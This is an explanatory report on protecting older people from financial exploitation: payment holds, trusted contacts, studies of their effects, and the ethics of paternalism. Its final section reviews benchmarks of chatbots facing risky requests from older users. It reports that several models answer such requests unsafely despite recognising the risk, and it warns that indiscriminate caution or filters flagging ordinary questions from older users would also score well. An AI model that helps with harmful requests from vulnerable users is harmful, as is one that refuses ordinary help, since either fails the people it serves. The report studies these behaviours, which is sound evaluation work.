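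The survey covered 158 banks in September and October 2024, but only the 42 that had used a hold law could describe the results. Eighteen of them (43 per cent) said the law had been useful in preventing exploitation, and 14 said it was too early to tell. Nearly half had notified a customer's trusted contact. One New Hampshire banker said the law had helped save a client from losing $30,000.

These answers are encouraging but weak evidence. The banks gave opinions and didn't compare the losses of customers whose payments were held with those of similar customers whose payments went through. About two in five also said they rarely used the law, so they had little experience to judge by. More than half wanted longer holds, which suggests that holds often expire before the banks have an answer.

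Customers often dislike holds. About 45 per cent of the 42 banks reported negative reactions and 17 per cent positive ones, and 17 per cent said that customers had closed their accounts. Several bankers said that customers became more appreciative once they understood that someone had been trying to defraud them. Cohen (2026) reports in *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze* that an 86-year-old man from Dallas moved to Merrill Lynch after his broker blocked a withdrawal. FINRA accepts that holds may make customers miss investment opportunities and drive some away, but says it can't estimate the cost.

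### What happened when states adopted the model act

Carlin and colleagues provide much better evidence. Thirty states had adopted the model act or similar provisions by the end of 2020, three of them before NASAA published its template. The other 27 acted at different times, so the researchers could compare counties where professionals had the new powers with counties where they didn't yet, or never did. In 3,139 counties, they counted the suspicious activity reports about elder exploitation that financial institutions sent to the Treasury each month from January 2014 to December 2020.

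This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly reports rose from 1.0 to 2.0 per county in states without the act, and from 1.0 to 1.7 in states that adopted it. Reports rose in both, but by 0.3 less where the act was in force, and the method attributes that 0.3 to the act. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

reports = β × (act in force) + county effect + month effect + other characteristics

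where β is the change that follows adoption. The county effect allows for lasting differences between places, and the month effect allows for the national rise in reports. The other characteristics include the number of older residents and their average income.

In the second half of the second year after adoption, counties had 0.296 fewer reports a month than the comparison predicted, or between three and four fewer a year. That was 23 per cent of the average of 1.3 reports a month, and it would be 12 per cent of the 2.4 that the average had reached by the end of the period. The researchers describe the fall as 7 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the monthly counts vary. That percentage is small because the standard deviation was large, at 4.1 reports, since four fifths of the counts were zero while a few large counties had dozens.

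The margin of error is wide, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.56 reports a month. Measuring reports per 100,000 older residents gives a second-year fall of about 7 per cent of the average, and a statistical model designed for counts gives about 14 per cent. Neither result is statistically significant on its own. Reports probably did fall, because all the estimates show a decrease, but 23 per cent is at the top of the range of estimates.

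The estimates have also changed between drafts. An early version from 2020, *Deputization*, reported a fall of 4 to 6 per cent in suspected cases and 4.5 per cent fewer personal bankruptcies. The August 2022 draft, the source of the detailed figures here, gives an average fall of 14 per cent over the whole period after adoption. The abstract of the version that Carlin and colleagues published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023 gives no figure and doesn't mention bankruptcies. *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary from Rice Business, puts the published estimate at 15 per cent; two of the researchers are from the same university. The estimates may have grown since 2020 partly because the later versions cover more time after adoption.

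Several checks support the view that the act caused the fall. Before adoption, reports followed similar trends in both groups of states. Reports of insider trading and terrorist financing didn't change afterwards, so institutions hadn't simply become less willing to report. The fall was larger in counties with more investment advisers per person, and there was no effect in counties without advisers or brokers.

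### Less abuse or fewer reports?

Reports can fall even if abuse doesn't. If an adviser calls a client's daughter and learns that a strange transfer is a deposit on a flat, the adviser has nothing suspicious to report. The new laws may also have made staff more alert and therefore more likely to report, which would hide some of the benefit.

The count also doesn't show whether a hold stopped a transfer, because institutions must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more even if the money never leaves the account. A broker who stops a $20,000 transfer to a scammer files the same report as one who lets it through. The act can reduce reports by reducing abuse only if it stops the abuse before the sums reach $5,000 or deters people from trying. Carlin and colleagues suggest that relatives may learn about the safeguards when a client names a trusted contact, and then decide not to exploit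 the client.

To separate these explanations, the researchers used crimes that local police had recorded in an FBI database. They counted only financial crimes in which the victim lost money, which excludes suspicions that a phone call cleared up. They compared victims aged 65 and over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. The younger group is a good comparison because the act mainly protects the older one, while other changes in the state, such as a new police unit, would probably have affected both.

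| Time since adoption | Change in reports to the Treasury, per county per month | Change in police-recorded crimes against over-65s, per state per month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 months | −0.12 | −2.0 |
| 18 to 23 months | −0.30* | −3.7 |
| 30 to 35 months | −0.39* | −5.8 |
| 42 to 47 months | −0.57* | −11.5* |

*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The averages were 1.3 reports per county and 51 crimes per state.*

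Recorded crime also fell, which makes it less likely that advisers were just filing fewer reports. The fall of 3.7 crimes a month in the second year is about 7 per cent of the average, but it could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger from the third year, though the last row includes only the nine states that had adopted such laws by mid-2017. A gradual effect is plausible because firms had to train staff and collect contacts' names.

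The police figures are also incomplete, because agencies covering only about a third of the American population contributed to the database in 2013. And if an adviser tells a family about a theft, the family may settle the matter privately, which would reduce recorded crime without reducing theft. Still, two sources with different weaknesses both show a fall, which is stronger evidence than any study of teller training has produced.

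The researchers can't tell whether calling a trusted contact or holding a payment did more to protect people, because states introduced both powers at once. The head of Alabama's securities division told them that firms handled nine out of ten cases by contacting a trusted contact and used holds as a last resort. If this is typical, most of the protection comes from the call, although the possibility of a hold may make people take it more seriously.

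### Which victims benefited

Reports fell most where older people seemed isolated. The researchers measured isolation by how likely two Facebook users in a county were to be friends, and by the number of religious congregations per person. Tarik Umar, one of the researchers, said in Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases* that an adviser can be especially helpful to people with few social connections.

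The stronger effect in counties with weaker social connections is a little surprising, because the law relies partly on a friend or relative. Perhaps isolated clients benefited mainly from the adviser's own attention and power to delay a payment. But the finding is about counties, so it doesn't show that the isolated people within them were protected, and it comes only from the Treasury reports. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 draft, which said that the laws worked through "deeper social connections". The result on isolation should therefore carry less weight than the overall fall.

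The study is weaker evidence about romance scams than about theft by relatives. After states adopted the act, reports from banks, which mostly concern relatives and carers, fell, but reports from money-transfer companies, which mostly concern overseas scams, did not. This doesn't prove that holds fail against scammers, because money-transfer companies don't employ the advisers and brokers who gained the new powers. But if deterrence explains much of the fall, the act will have done less for romance-scam victims. A relative may well hear that the family's adviser can now block a withdrawal, while a scammer abroad may never learn which states have such a law.

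Trusted contacts and holds might still help when a romance-scam victim is selling investments to pay the scammer. An adviser who sees a cautious client suddenly try to empty a retirement account can stop the sale and call her trusted contact, such as her son. He may be the first person outside the relationship to hear about it.

### When the contact is the problem

The most obvious person to name as a trusted contact is often a relative who already helps with the customer's money, and that relative has the best opportunity to steal it. Rice Business describes an Alabama man who used a power of attorney to defraud an elderly relative of $500,000. Financial Planning cites an AARP estimate that people known to the victim cause 72 per cent of all elder fraud. Only a small minority of relatives steal, but the share of dishonest contacts could be much higher among the cases that prompt a broker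 to call one.

The exception for contacts who may be involved helps only if the broker suspects the right person. If the trusted contact is a nephew, suspecting him is easy when his name is on the transfer, but much harder when he has persuaded his uncle to withdraw cash "for a new roof". Calling the nephew then warns him that the broker is suspicious and lets him confirm the story about the roof, so the broker may release the money with more confidence than if it had called nobody.

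A romance scammer could exploit the same weakness. A customer who opens an account six months into the relationship may well name the scammer as her contact, because he is the person she trusts most. Firms might catch this by asking how the customer knows the contact and for how long, or by checking the name again when a new partner or helper appears. FINRA's proposal to let customers use one contact for all their accounts would close gaps in coverage, but it would also extend a bad choice to every account, so customers should be able to change the contact easily.

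Honest contacts can do harm too. A son who rings his father and calls him a fool may push him further towards the scammer. The father may also stop confiding in the broker who alerted his son. A daughter who expects to inherit has a reason to oppose any large gift, including one to a real partner. A contact who is too ashamed to discuss the situation may tell the broker that everything is fine.

Many people have no suitable contact. Those who have outlived their spouse and friends may have nobody to name, and a contact named when an account was opened may since have died or moved away. If a scammer has cut the victim off from family, the contact may not have spoken to the victim for months. In these cases, the institution has to rely on its own staff, the authorities and payment holds.

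The order of the steps can limit some of the damage. If the broker places the hold before calling anyone, a dishonest contact can't get the money out while the broker checks the story. Talking to the customer alone first may also reveal that the contact is the problem, or that the payment is sensible and nobody else needs to know. A second contact from outside the family would give the broker someone else to ask.

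Carlin and colleagues measured the combined effect of these calls and holds, so their results include any harm that bad contacts did, but don't show how common that harm was. Brokers could find out fairly easily by recording, each time they call a contact, whether the payment went ahead, whether it later proved fraudulent, and whether the customer still wanted the same contact a year later.

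## When does protection harm the person protected?

Banks, police forces and regulators count the money an intervention saves, but they seldom ask how the customer fared afterwards. A payment hold, a call to a son or a long talk in a back office can leave someone humiliated, short of money or less willing to confide in anyone, even when the suspicion of fraud was correct. Evidence of these harms comes mostly from small interview studies and individual complaints, which show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

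### Customers whom the bank was right to stop

In Minnesota, a financial institution can hold a transaction for three weeks if it believes an older customer is the victim of fraud or abuse. DeLiema (2025), in *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety*, reports that officials opened 638 investigations in 2024 after referrals for such holds. About a fifth led to holds, which protected $8 million.

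DeLiema and two colleagues also held 12 interviews with victims or their representatives. The victims were 75 on average and had lost between $3,500 and $240,000. According to *Financial Protection vs Autonomy* (Gao, DeLiema and Bindra, 2025), more than half appreciated the bank's attempt to keep them safe, but others felt that it had infringed their right to manage their own money. Some couldn't reach money they needed for everyday expenses. A few had longer-lasting trouble with closed credit card accounts, lower credit scores or opening an account elsewhere. A later paper on the same interviews, *Financial Protection Versus Self-Determination* (Gao, DeLiema and Bindra, 2026), adds that many didn't understand what the hold was for or how long it would last, which soured their relationship with the bank.

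The interviewees also described anxiety, depression, shame and loneliness, though the fraud may have caused much of this. DeLiema's summary stresses anger and mistrust towards the banks and leaves out the appreciative majority. Anger and appreciation are both plausible, even in the same person, and 12 interviews are too few to show which is more common.

Shame can follow even a gentle and successful intervention. KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors* describes a 76-year-old widow in Rhode Island who tried to withdraw $70,000 in cash. Someone posing as a criminal investigator had told her to do it. The teller quietly messaged the branch manager, who had known the woman for years, and the scam ended in the manager's office. The widow lost no money, but she was so mortified that she hasn't even told her family. She would probably have felt worse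 if she had lost the money. But her family can't watch for the next attempt if they don't know about this one, and if the bank had phoned them without asking her, it would have exposed what she wanted to hide.

The most detailed evidence on restricting people comes from Australia. Chew, Ponsford and Gould (2024), in *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, interviewed 20 clinicians and service providers about 34 scams against people with brain injuries, half of them romance or friendship scams. Talking about the scams often made clients angry. One man became so agitated that his clinician had to change the subject, and a psychologist who exposed a scam found her client "momentarily angry that I ruined her friendship". Supervision caused other problems. One mother started checking her son's bank statements, and the clinician thought her loss of trust in him was the biggest consequence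 of the episode. Another client hid his spending from staff to prove he could make good decisions.

Still, the restrictions did save money. One man couldn't pay his scammer because of what he called a "stupid administration order", which put a trustee in charge of his finances. Seventeen of the 20 clinicians interviewed had clients who had lost savings, inheritances or compensation payouts, so leaving people alone could also harm them. These findings are the clinicians' impressions, not the clients' own accounts. Many of the clients had injuries that impaired their insight, and a scam victim without such an injury might react differently.

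### Customers whom the bank was wrong about

An intervention burdens someone who was never in danger and gives them no benefit. In 2022 a British woman, "Mrs G", wrote two cheques for services she had received, and Santander's fraud system flagged them. When the bank phoned her, she was uneasy about answering its security questions, a sensible reaction to an unexpected call about money. The bank stopped the cheques and blocked her account. When she came to the branch, staff refused to give her £100 in cash, although the bank's own letter said she could still withdraw cash with her card. She became very upset, and staff called the police, as they did again on a later visit.

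Mrs G said the experience humiliated her. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British financial firms and their customers, ruled on her complaint in *DRN-3972098* (2023). The ombudsman found the block reasonable, but thought the bank should have calmed the situation before it reached that point, and awarded her £100.

Another of the service's decisions, *DRN-4474755*, concerns a couple who wanted to send their daughter £5,000 for a mortgage payment. The mother had just installed the Barclays app, the money had recently arrived from abroad, and the daughter did some of the talking when they phoned the bank. The adviser suspected a scam or coercion and refused to lift the block, but a second adviser lifted it the same day. The family complained of racial discrimination. The ombudsman listened to the call and heard only a confused adviser trying to follow a process.

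Fraud training teaches staff to be suspicious when a second person speaks for the customer. Families who move money across borders, or whose children help with the banking, will arouse this suspicion more often than others, even if no member of staff is prejudiced. We can't tell from complaints how many such customers there are, because most people who are only mildly annoyed by a block don't write to an ombudsman.

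### Does pressure backfire?

Psychologists call the urge to do the opposite of what one is told because one feels controlled "reactance". The nearest example in the fraud evidence is one of the Australian clients, who pursued an online relationship all the harder because other people controlled so much of his life. It was "the only thing he thinks he could independently do". The Wisconsin Bankers Association's *Why Fraud Victims Get Defensive and What Banks Can Do About It* links defensive reactions to older customers' pride in managing their own finances and to the emotional groundwork scammers lay beforehand. Either could explain why a customer gets angry at the counter. To separate them, researchers would need to randomly assign suspected victims a forceful or gentle version of the same message and count how many in each group go on to pay.

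Young scam victims in China seem to have disregarded warnings because they didn't think the messages were about them, not because they resented being told what to do. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 people aged 18 to 25 who had lost money to online scams. Nine remembered seeing a warning from the payment platform. Six skipped the warnings, four came up with their own innocent explanation, and two asked the scammer about it (some did more than one of these). They told the researchers that they had taken the warning for a general notice or a fault in the app.

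Wen and colleagues then tried blunter warnings on real payments through Alipay, China's largest payment platform. About 4 million users whose transactions looked risky saw the usual "Beware of Fraud" message, while 43,015 others, chosen at random, read that their current transaction was very likely a deception. Fraud followed 0.24 per cent of the usual warnings and 0.13 per cent of the blunt ones. The paper reports a 62 per cent reduction, but these rates give 46 per cent. The blunt warning may have provoked reactance in some users, but it evidently helped a larger number.

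This improvement also meant more interruptions for users who were in no danger. The share of warnings after which someone went ahead with a safe payment fell from 94.6 to 90.4 per cent, which works out to about 38 interrupted payments for every fraud prevented. An interrupted phone payment is a small nuisance, but the same ratio would be hard to defend if each alarm brought a visit from the police or a social worker.

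### What follows a report to protective services

In most American states, certain professionals must report suspected elder abuse to adult protective services. *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse* (Kohn, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on these laws and found no direct evidence that they make older people safer.

The agencies accept about 62 per cent of reports for investigation. An investigator then tries to establish whether abuse has occurred and may offer services, which a person with mental capacity can usually refuse. Kohn and colleagues found five studies of whether a legal duty to report affects the number of reports. Three detected no effect and two detected an increase. None of the four studies of investigation outcomes found that the duty raised the share of reports that investigators confirmed. After Washington State introduced its law in 1985, reports nearly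 doubled, but many of the extra ones led to no useful action.

Some people lose their independence after a report. In Wisconsin's data, 7 per cent of reports led to a referral for guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to make a person's decisions, and 5 per cent led to a protective placement. In a study of 211 clients in New Jersey, 74 moved into nursing homes or other institutions. But the agencies also deal with neglect and physical abuse, and some of those clients may have needed residential care anyway. The figures don't show how often reports about romance scams lead to these outcomes, but the risk for those reports is probably much lower.

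In a multi-state study that Kohn and colleagues cite, about 70 per cent of people who accepted help from protective services said they were satisfied, but just over half said they felt safer afterwards. A report can also damage the person's relationship with whoever made it. In a survey of 336 Alabama doctors, 29 per cent expected reporting to harm their relationship with the patient. The patient may then lose a doctor who could have kept helping.

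Most of this evidence concerns the legal duty to report, so it doesn't show that any particular report does harm. A voluntary report about someone who is confused, isolated and losing money every week may be the best thing anyone can do. Kohn and colleagues accept that states won't repeal their reporting laws and suggest exceptions instead, such as one for victims whose cognitive capacity isn't diminished. Wisconsin already exempts professionals who believe a report would be against the older person's interests and who record why. According to the state's manual, they should consider the person's wishes, the value of keeping that person's trust, and whether a report might make matters worse.

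### Does stopping a scam respect the victim's autonomy?

A serious reply to these complaints from defenders of intervention is that someone who pays a scammer hasn't made a voluntary choice, because she doesn't know what she is paying for. On this view, interrupting her is soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice that is uninformed or not voluntary, whereas hard paternalism overrides a choice that is informed and free. Soft paternalism would then respect her autonomy, because it helps her do what she really wants.

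The argument goes back to John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, the bystander must let him go.

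The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this into a general rule. In a passage that Arneson (1980) quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg allows the state to prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. The second condition matters to banks because it can justify intervening in genuine payments too. Santander couldn't know whether Mrs G's cheques were safe until someone had talked to her.

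A payment can still be voluntary when the person making it has been deceived. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a couple lost £700,000 after a fraudster posing as an official investigator persuaded them to move their savings to "safe accounts" in the United Arab Emirates. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions in her branch and confirmed each payment by phone. She argued that the bank should have refused because she had not really intended to pay criminals. The UK Supreme Court rejected this, quoting an earlier judge, "Fraud does not negative intention", and held that the bank had no duty to refuse her instruction.

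The court was interpreting a contract, not settling a moral question, but it drew a useful distinction between intending an act and knowing the important facts about it. Mrs Philipp intended the payments, just as the man intends to walk across the bridge, but neither knew the most important fact. Under soft paternalism, that ignorance is enough to justify intervening, so its defenders can call such choices "uninformed" instead of "involuntary".

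The intervener must know something the other person doesn't. The court suggested that if the police give a bank reliable information about a fraud, it may be right for the bank to tell the customer and check that she still wants to pay. The size and destination of the payment didn't count in the same way, because Mrs Philipp already knew both. This seems slightly too strict as an ethical test. Mrs Philipp knew she was sending £400,000 to a company in the Emirates, but a bank may also know that victims of safe-account fraud make payments like this. Because that knowledge is about other customers, it justifies a question and a short delay more easily than a refusal.

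It is harder to say when the interference must end. Mill's man understands as soon as somebody finds the right words, but a fraud victim may not. A detective warned the Philipps before their first payment and again after the second, but they refused to deal with her. At one point the fraudster made his call appear to come from her number. After the police alerted Barclays, the bank froze the account, which stopped a third payment of £250,000. The couple invented an urgent contract to try to get the money released, and accepted the truth only after the detective's third visit, ten days after the freeze. Research by Which?, the British consumer organisation, likewise found that victims who already believed the scammer's story tried to check it but still couldn't detect the fraud.

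A customer can be told about a danger without understanding it, so a bank can reasonably keep a hold in place after she dismisses the first warning. But if the bank treats every refusal to believe it as ignorance, she can get her money back only by agreeing, and soft paternalism has become hard paternalism. Time limits on holds help prevent this, as does requiring stronger evidence for longer delays. An unusual payment might justify a day's hold, while a recipient who appears in earlier fraud reports might justify weeks.

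A justified interruption doesn't justify every step that follows. A bystander who stops a man from crossing a bridge has no right to tell the man's children, or to ban him from crossing other bridges. A report that leads to guardianship affects many choices the scammer never influenced, so one uninformed payment can't justify it. Such a report needs separate evidence about the person's capacity.

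### Capacity and the dignity of risk

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires courts and professionals to presume that an adult has capacity unless someone shows otherwise. They can't treat a decision as proof of incapacity merely because it is unwise, and they must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that the person can't. These rules don't forbid a bank from interrupting a scam, because a person with full capacity can still be deceived. But under them, the fact that a woman is sending money to a man she has never met doesn't by itself show that she can't manage her affairs.

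English judges have resisted a similar inference about marriage. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection considers correct legal test* describes a November 2025 case about an elderly woman with dementia. The judge held that the test was her capacity to marry in general, not to marry one particular person. If the test depended on the partner, relatives who disapproved of him could more easily present their disapproval as evidence that she lacked capacity.

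Some of the Australian clinicians' concerns went beyond legal capacity to what disability advocates call the dignity of risk, the idea that people should be free to take ordinary risks because life is diminished without them. One interviewee said a client's depression came less from being scammed than from losing access to his money, which he regarded as his right even if it left him exposed.

The dignity of risk protects the freedom to look for love online, which always involves some exposure to scammers. Taken literally, it doesn't cover the scam itself, because someone who pays an invented fiancée has no chance of the life she promises, whereas someone who lends money to an unreliable friend might be repaid. A carer who takes away the tablet to prevent the next scam also prevents any genuine friendships the person could have had online.

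### Three hard cases

Suppose a retired man suspects that his online girlfriend isn't real, but sends her £50 a month because her messages are the best part of his day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values, and his choice, if it is a mistake at all, is a mistake about values. Stopping him would be hard paternalism. Some of the Australian clients were in a similar position, recognising the warning signs but badly wanting a relationship. One promised to stop even though he saw the scammer as "the only solution". Company from other people might help someone like this more than further proof of the scam would.

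But a man who only "suspects" she is fake may still be hoping she is real. Somebody he trusts could ask whether he would still pay if he knew for certain that she was fake. If he would, and can afford it, the decision is his. If he later wants to send his pension savings instead of £50, it is fair to ask again. The bank may also have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with his welfare, such as not wanting to finance criminals. Refusing for such a reason isn't paternalism, and the bank should tell him honestly why it refused.

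An English court went further in a case about a real partner. BU, a 70-year-old woman with vascular dementia, considered her relationship with a man nearly 20 years younger central to her happiness, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Coercive control, capacity and the resolution of an ethical dilemma*. The judge found that BU had the capacity to marry, but also that the man was coercing and controlling her, and barred the two from entering a civil partnership. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, notes that the judge ordered a review after 12 months. BU's capacity and sincere wishes didn't establish that she was choosing freely. A judge can hear evidence of coercion before deciding that question, whereas a bank clerk usually has only an impression.

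Suppose a grandmother wants to give £10,000 to a grandson who is always asking for money, and she knows what he is like. His greed doesn't make her decision less voluntary, and an adult may be generous to people who don't deserve it. The gift would be less voluntary if he had lied about what it was for, if he had threatened to stop visiting, or if she didn't grasp how much she was giving away. Staff can ask her about each of these in private. If none applies, the bank should make the payment, however foolish the staff think it is.

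A bank can also defer too much to a customer's apparent wishes. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank agrees to reimburse $290,000 to elderly customer* (2025) describes a New Zealand case in which a man called Alec won the trust of an elderly friend, Herman, and withdrew $394,000 from his account in under two years. Alec repeatedly emptied the account, then arranged transfers from Herman's savings to refill it. Herman's brother complained that Herman didn't have the mental capacity to arrange those transfers without prompting, and the bank agreed to pay back $290,000. The pattern of withdrawals and the doubt about Herman's capacity gave the bank far better grounds to intervene than a grandmother's single gift would.

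A man with fluctuating dementia may understand a payment at ten in the morning and not at six in the evening. An overnight hold suits him because it lets the bank ask him again when he is at his best. If he then explains the payment clearly, his diagnosis is no reason to refuse it. The risk is that staff will keep questioning him until he says no to the payment, because that is the answer they prefer.

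It would be fairer to ask him during a good spell what he wants the bank to do in a bad one, such as limit his withdrawals or call a particular friend. Some philosophers defend brief interventions by arguing that people would agree to them if they knew how their judgement might fail. This man can actually agree in advance. If he refuses, he has accepted a risk he understands, though the bank may still delay a payment he plainly doesn't understand when he makes it.

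### Which interventions are easier to defend

Reversible interventions are easier to defend. A bank that holds a gift overnight can release it in the morning. But a longer hold may leave bills unpaid, which releasing the money later won't fix, so Gao and colleagues recommend leaving victims with access to some of their funds. Guardianship and a move to a nursing home are far harder to undo, so they need much stronger evidence.

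Telling a customer's daughter about a suspected scam is in one way worse than holding the payment, because the disclosure can't be undone. By default, the bank should speak to the customer first and ask whom, if anyone, she wants to involve. She may have already answered by naming a trusted contact, provided she understood what she was agreeing to. The case for overriding her wishes is strongest when she can't understand the danger and the loss would be severe.

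Rules based on age are objectionable for a different reason. They are simple to apply, but they single out a great many competent people. Kohn and colleagues found that in about half of American states, a person's age or age-related difficulties can be enough for mandatory-reporting laws to cover them. Yet in one large American sample, about three quarters of people aged 50 and over had no cognitive impairment, and another 17 per cent had only mild impairment. States largely copied these laws from the rules on child abuse, although adults have a right to make decisions that children don't.

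Customers also need a way to contest the suspicion, and banks often fail to provide one. Grant (2024), in *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB*, reports that many American banks didn't tell customers their accounts were frozen, while others told them but didn't explain how to lift the freeze. In Britain, a Santander customer of more than 20 years complained that staff had made her feel like a criminal when they told her in the branch that her account was blocked. The bank removed the block four days later without telling her, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5590104*.

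If someone successfully challenges a restriction, that should also count in later decisions about restricting them. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer, Isabel, who had been buying cryptocurrency since 2023. Her bank blocked her over a $1,000 purchase in July 2025, restored her access after a conversation the next morning, and blocked her again over a $2,000 purchase in August. A second check may have been reasonable, since scammers often work up to larger sums. But the bank could have explained its remaining concerns so that she could address them, and told her how to regain access.

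## Can a chatbot tell that a user is being exploited?

Bank staff who suspect a scam can look at the customer's account, but a chatbot has to work from what the user types. Few people in the middle of a romance scam would describe it as one. When several research groups tested whether language models can spot exploitation from text, the models caught between none and nearly all of the scams, depending on the model, how much of the conversation it received and what the researchers counted as danger.

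### The evidence available to a bank and to a chatbot

In the earlier example, a woman asks a chatbot to help word a loan application for a fiancé whose equipment is stuck in customs. Her bank and the chatbot have different parts of the evidence.

| Evidence | Bank | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Every amount and date on the account | Only those she mentions |
| Recipient | Account details, and perhaps earlier fraud reports | Her description of him |
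| Relationship | Usually nothing until staff ask | Her story, drafts of her replies, and his messages if she pastes them in |
| Mood | Only in a branch or on the phone | The tone of what she writes |
| Secrecy | Rarely visible | Requests such as help hiding the loan from her daughter |

Banks tend to get evidence of a scam late, because the first payments are often too small to stand out. A user may mention the scammer to a chatbot sooner, but the chatbot usually can't tell whether she has paid him. It also can't be sure that she is describing her own life, since she might be writing a novel or asking for a friend.

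Secrecy and distress are ambiguous too. A woman who wants to hide money from her husband may be sending it to a scammer, or she may be preparing to leave a man who beats her. Unlike a chatbot, a bank could see where the money went.

Even experts often can't identify a scam from the text alone. For *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 real items, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam. Annotators marked 802 (29 per cent) as uncertain because they couldn't decide without outside information, such as the sender's address. Among the forum posts, which are probably closest to what a chatbot user would write, the share was 34 per cent.

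The best of the nine language models in that study matched the annotators' labels about 65 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better on the clear cases. But even a better model would have to get the sender's address from the user when it isn't in the text.

Of the 834 forum posts that annotators could classify, 716 involved scams, so people who ask whether something is a scam usually have good reason to. It is harder to protect someone who only asks for help with a loan application and doesn't ask whether they are being scammed.

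### GrandGuard

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GRANDGUARD*, tested how chatbots respond to risky requests from older people. They listed 50 types of risk, based on 25 reported incidents, 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum about elder care and six earlier studies. Financial exploitation is only one part of the list, which covers mental well-being, money, medicine, privacy and "toxicity", a category that includes manipulation and abuse.

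The resulting benchmark contains 10,404 labelled items (6,498 requests and 3,906 responses), half of them safe and half unsafe. The researchers wrote 500 requests, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and used GPT-5.1 to select those that fitted. They then gave 500 unsafe requests to ten models. A response counted as safe only if it pointed out the risk and gave no help that could make harm more likely. Two language models judged the responses, and the researchers settled the 18 per cent of cases where the two models' judgements differed.

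In a separate test, the researchers asked each model only to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The last column shows the results.

| Model | Safe responses | Responses that failed both criteria | Requests labelled unsafe when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 3.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87.4% | 5.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 13.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 15.4% | 95.2% |
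| Qwen3 Max | 43.8% | 15.0% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.6% | 17.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.2% | 19.0% | 42.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 13.6% | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 17.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 28.2% | 8.4% |

The models varied widely in how often they responded safely, but most failures met one of the two criteria. GPT-5.1 gave twice as many safe responses as gpt-oss-120b, yet the two failed both criteria equally often. A response that failed only one could be a harmless answer that left out a warning, or a clear warning followed by dangerous instructions. The published totals don't separate these, although the second is much worse for the user.

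Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 95 per cent of the requests unsafe when asked but responded safely to only 45 per cent. Fan and colleagues call this difference a "knowledge–action gap" and conclude that many models recognise risks without acting on them. The 95 per cent figure probably overstates what Gemini recognised, because every request in the test was unsafe and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 per cent.

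Better evidence for the gap comes from a step the researchers added, which flagged the request as dangerous and instructed the model to explain why and offer safer alternatives. Safe responses rose from 56 to 92 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 28 to 82 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. The models could evidently respond more carefully when prompted. But the instructions matched the scoring criteria almost exactly, and the test included no harmless requests, so it could not show whether the extra step makes responses to those worse.

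### Filters and their false alarms

Many companies also run a separate filter that checks messages for dangerous content. Fan and colleagues tested five general-purpose filters on the requests. The filters caught between 5.7 per cent of unsafe requests, for OpenAI's moderation tool, and 38 per cent, for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. These low rates are unsurprising because such filters mostly check for content like hate speech and explicit threats, which a polite question about adding a payee doesn't contain.

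Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, on the researchers' data raised the share of unsafe requests it caught from 36 to 96 per cent. Its precision (positive predictive value) after fine-tuning was also 96 per cent. Giving gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a detailed written policy, without retraining it, raised the share it caught from 38 to 86 per cent.

When the researchers trained Llama Guard without the safe rewrites of the unsafe requests, it still caught 96 per cent of the unsafe ones, but its precision fell to 52 per cent, hardly better than flagging everything. If half the test items were safe, as the accuracy figures suggest, this version wrongly flagged almost nine in ten safe items, compared with about 4 per cent for the full version. A filter trained only on unsafe examples may therefore learn little more than to flag older people's questions.

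Even the 4 per cent figure comes from an easy test, because a language model made the safe requests by removing the risky part from unsafe ones, and the filter was trained on hundreds of pairs made the same way. Real older users ask about recipes, grandchildren and pension forms, and nobody has measured how often the filter would flag such requests. Its precision would also be far lower in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are a small minority.

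The benchmark contained only unsafe requests, so it didn't test the ten chatbots for false positives. A chatbot that lectured every older user about every question could have scored close to 100 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may well have scored 90 per cent by judging each request sensibly, but the benchmark can't distinguish that from indiscriminate caution.

### When age makes a request unsafe

Under GrandGuard's rules, a request is unsafe if the user is recognisably old and the request matches one of the 50 risk types without mentioning precautions. Asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark is acceptable from a younger adult but unsafe from an older one. Fan and colleagues rightly argue that a fall is more dangerous for someone with limited mobility, but the rule applies to anyone recognisably old, including people who climb ladders every week.

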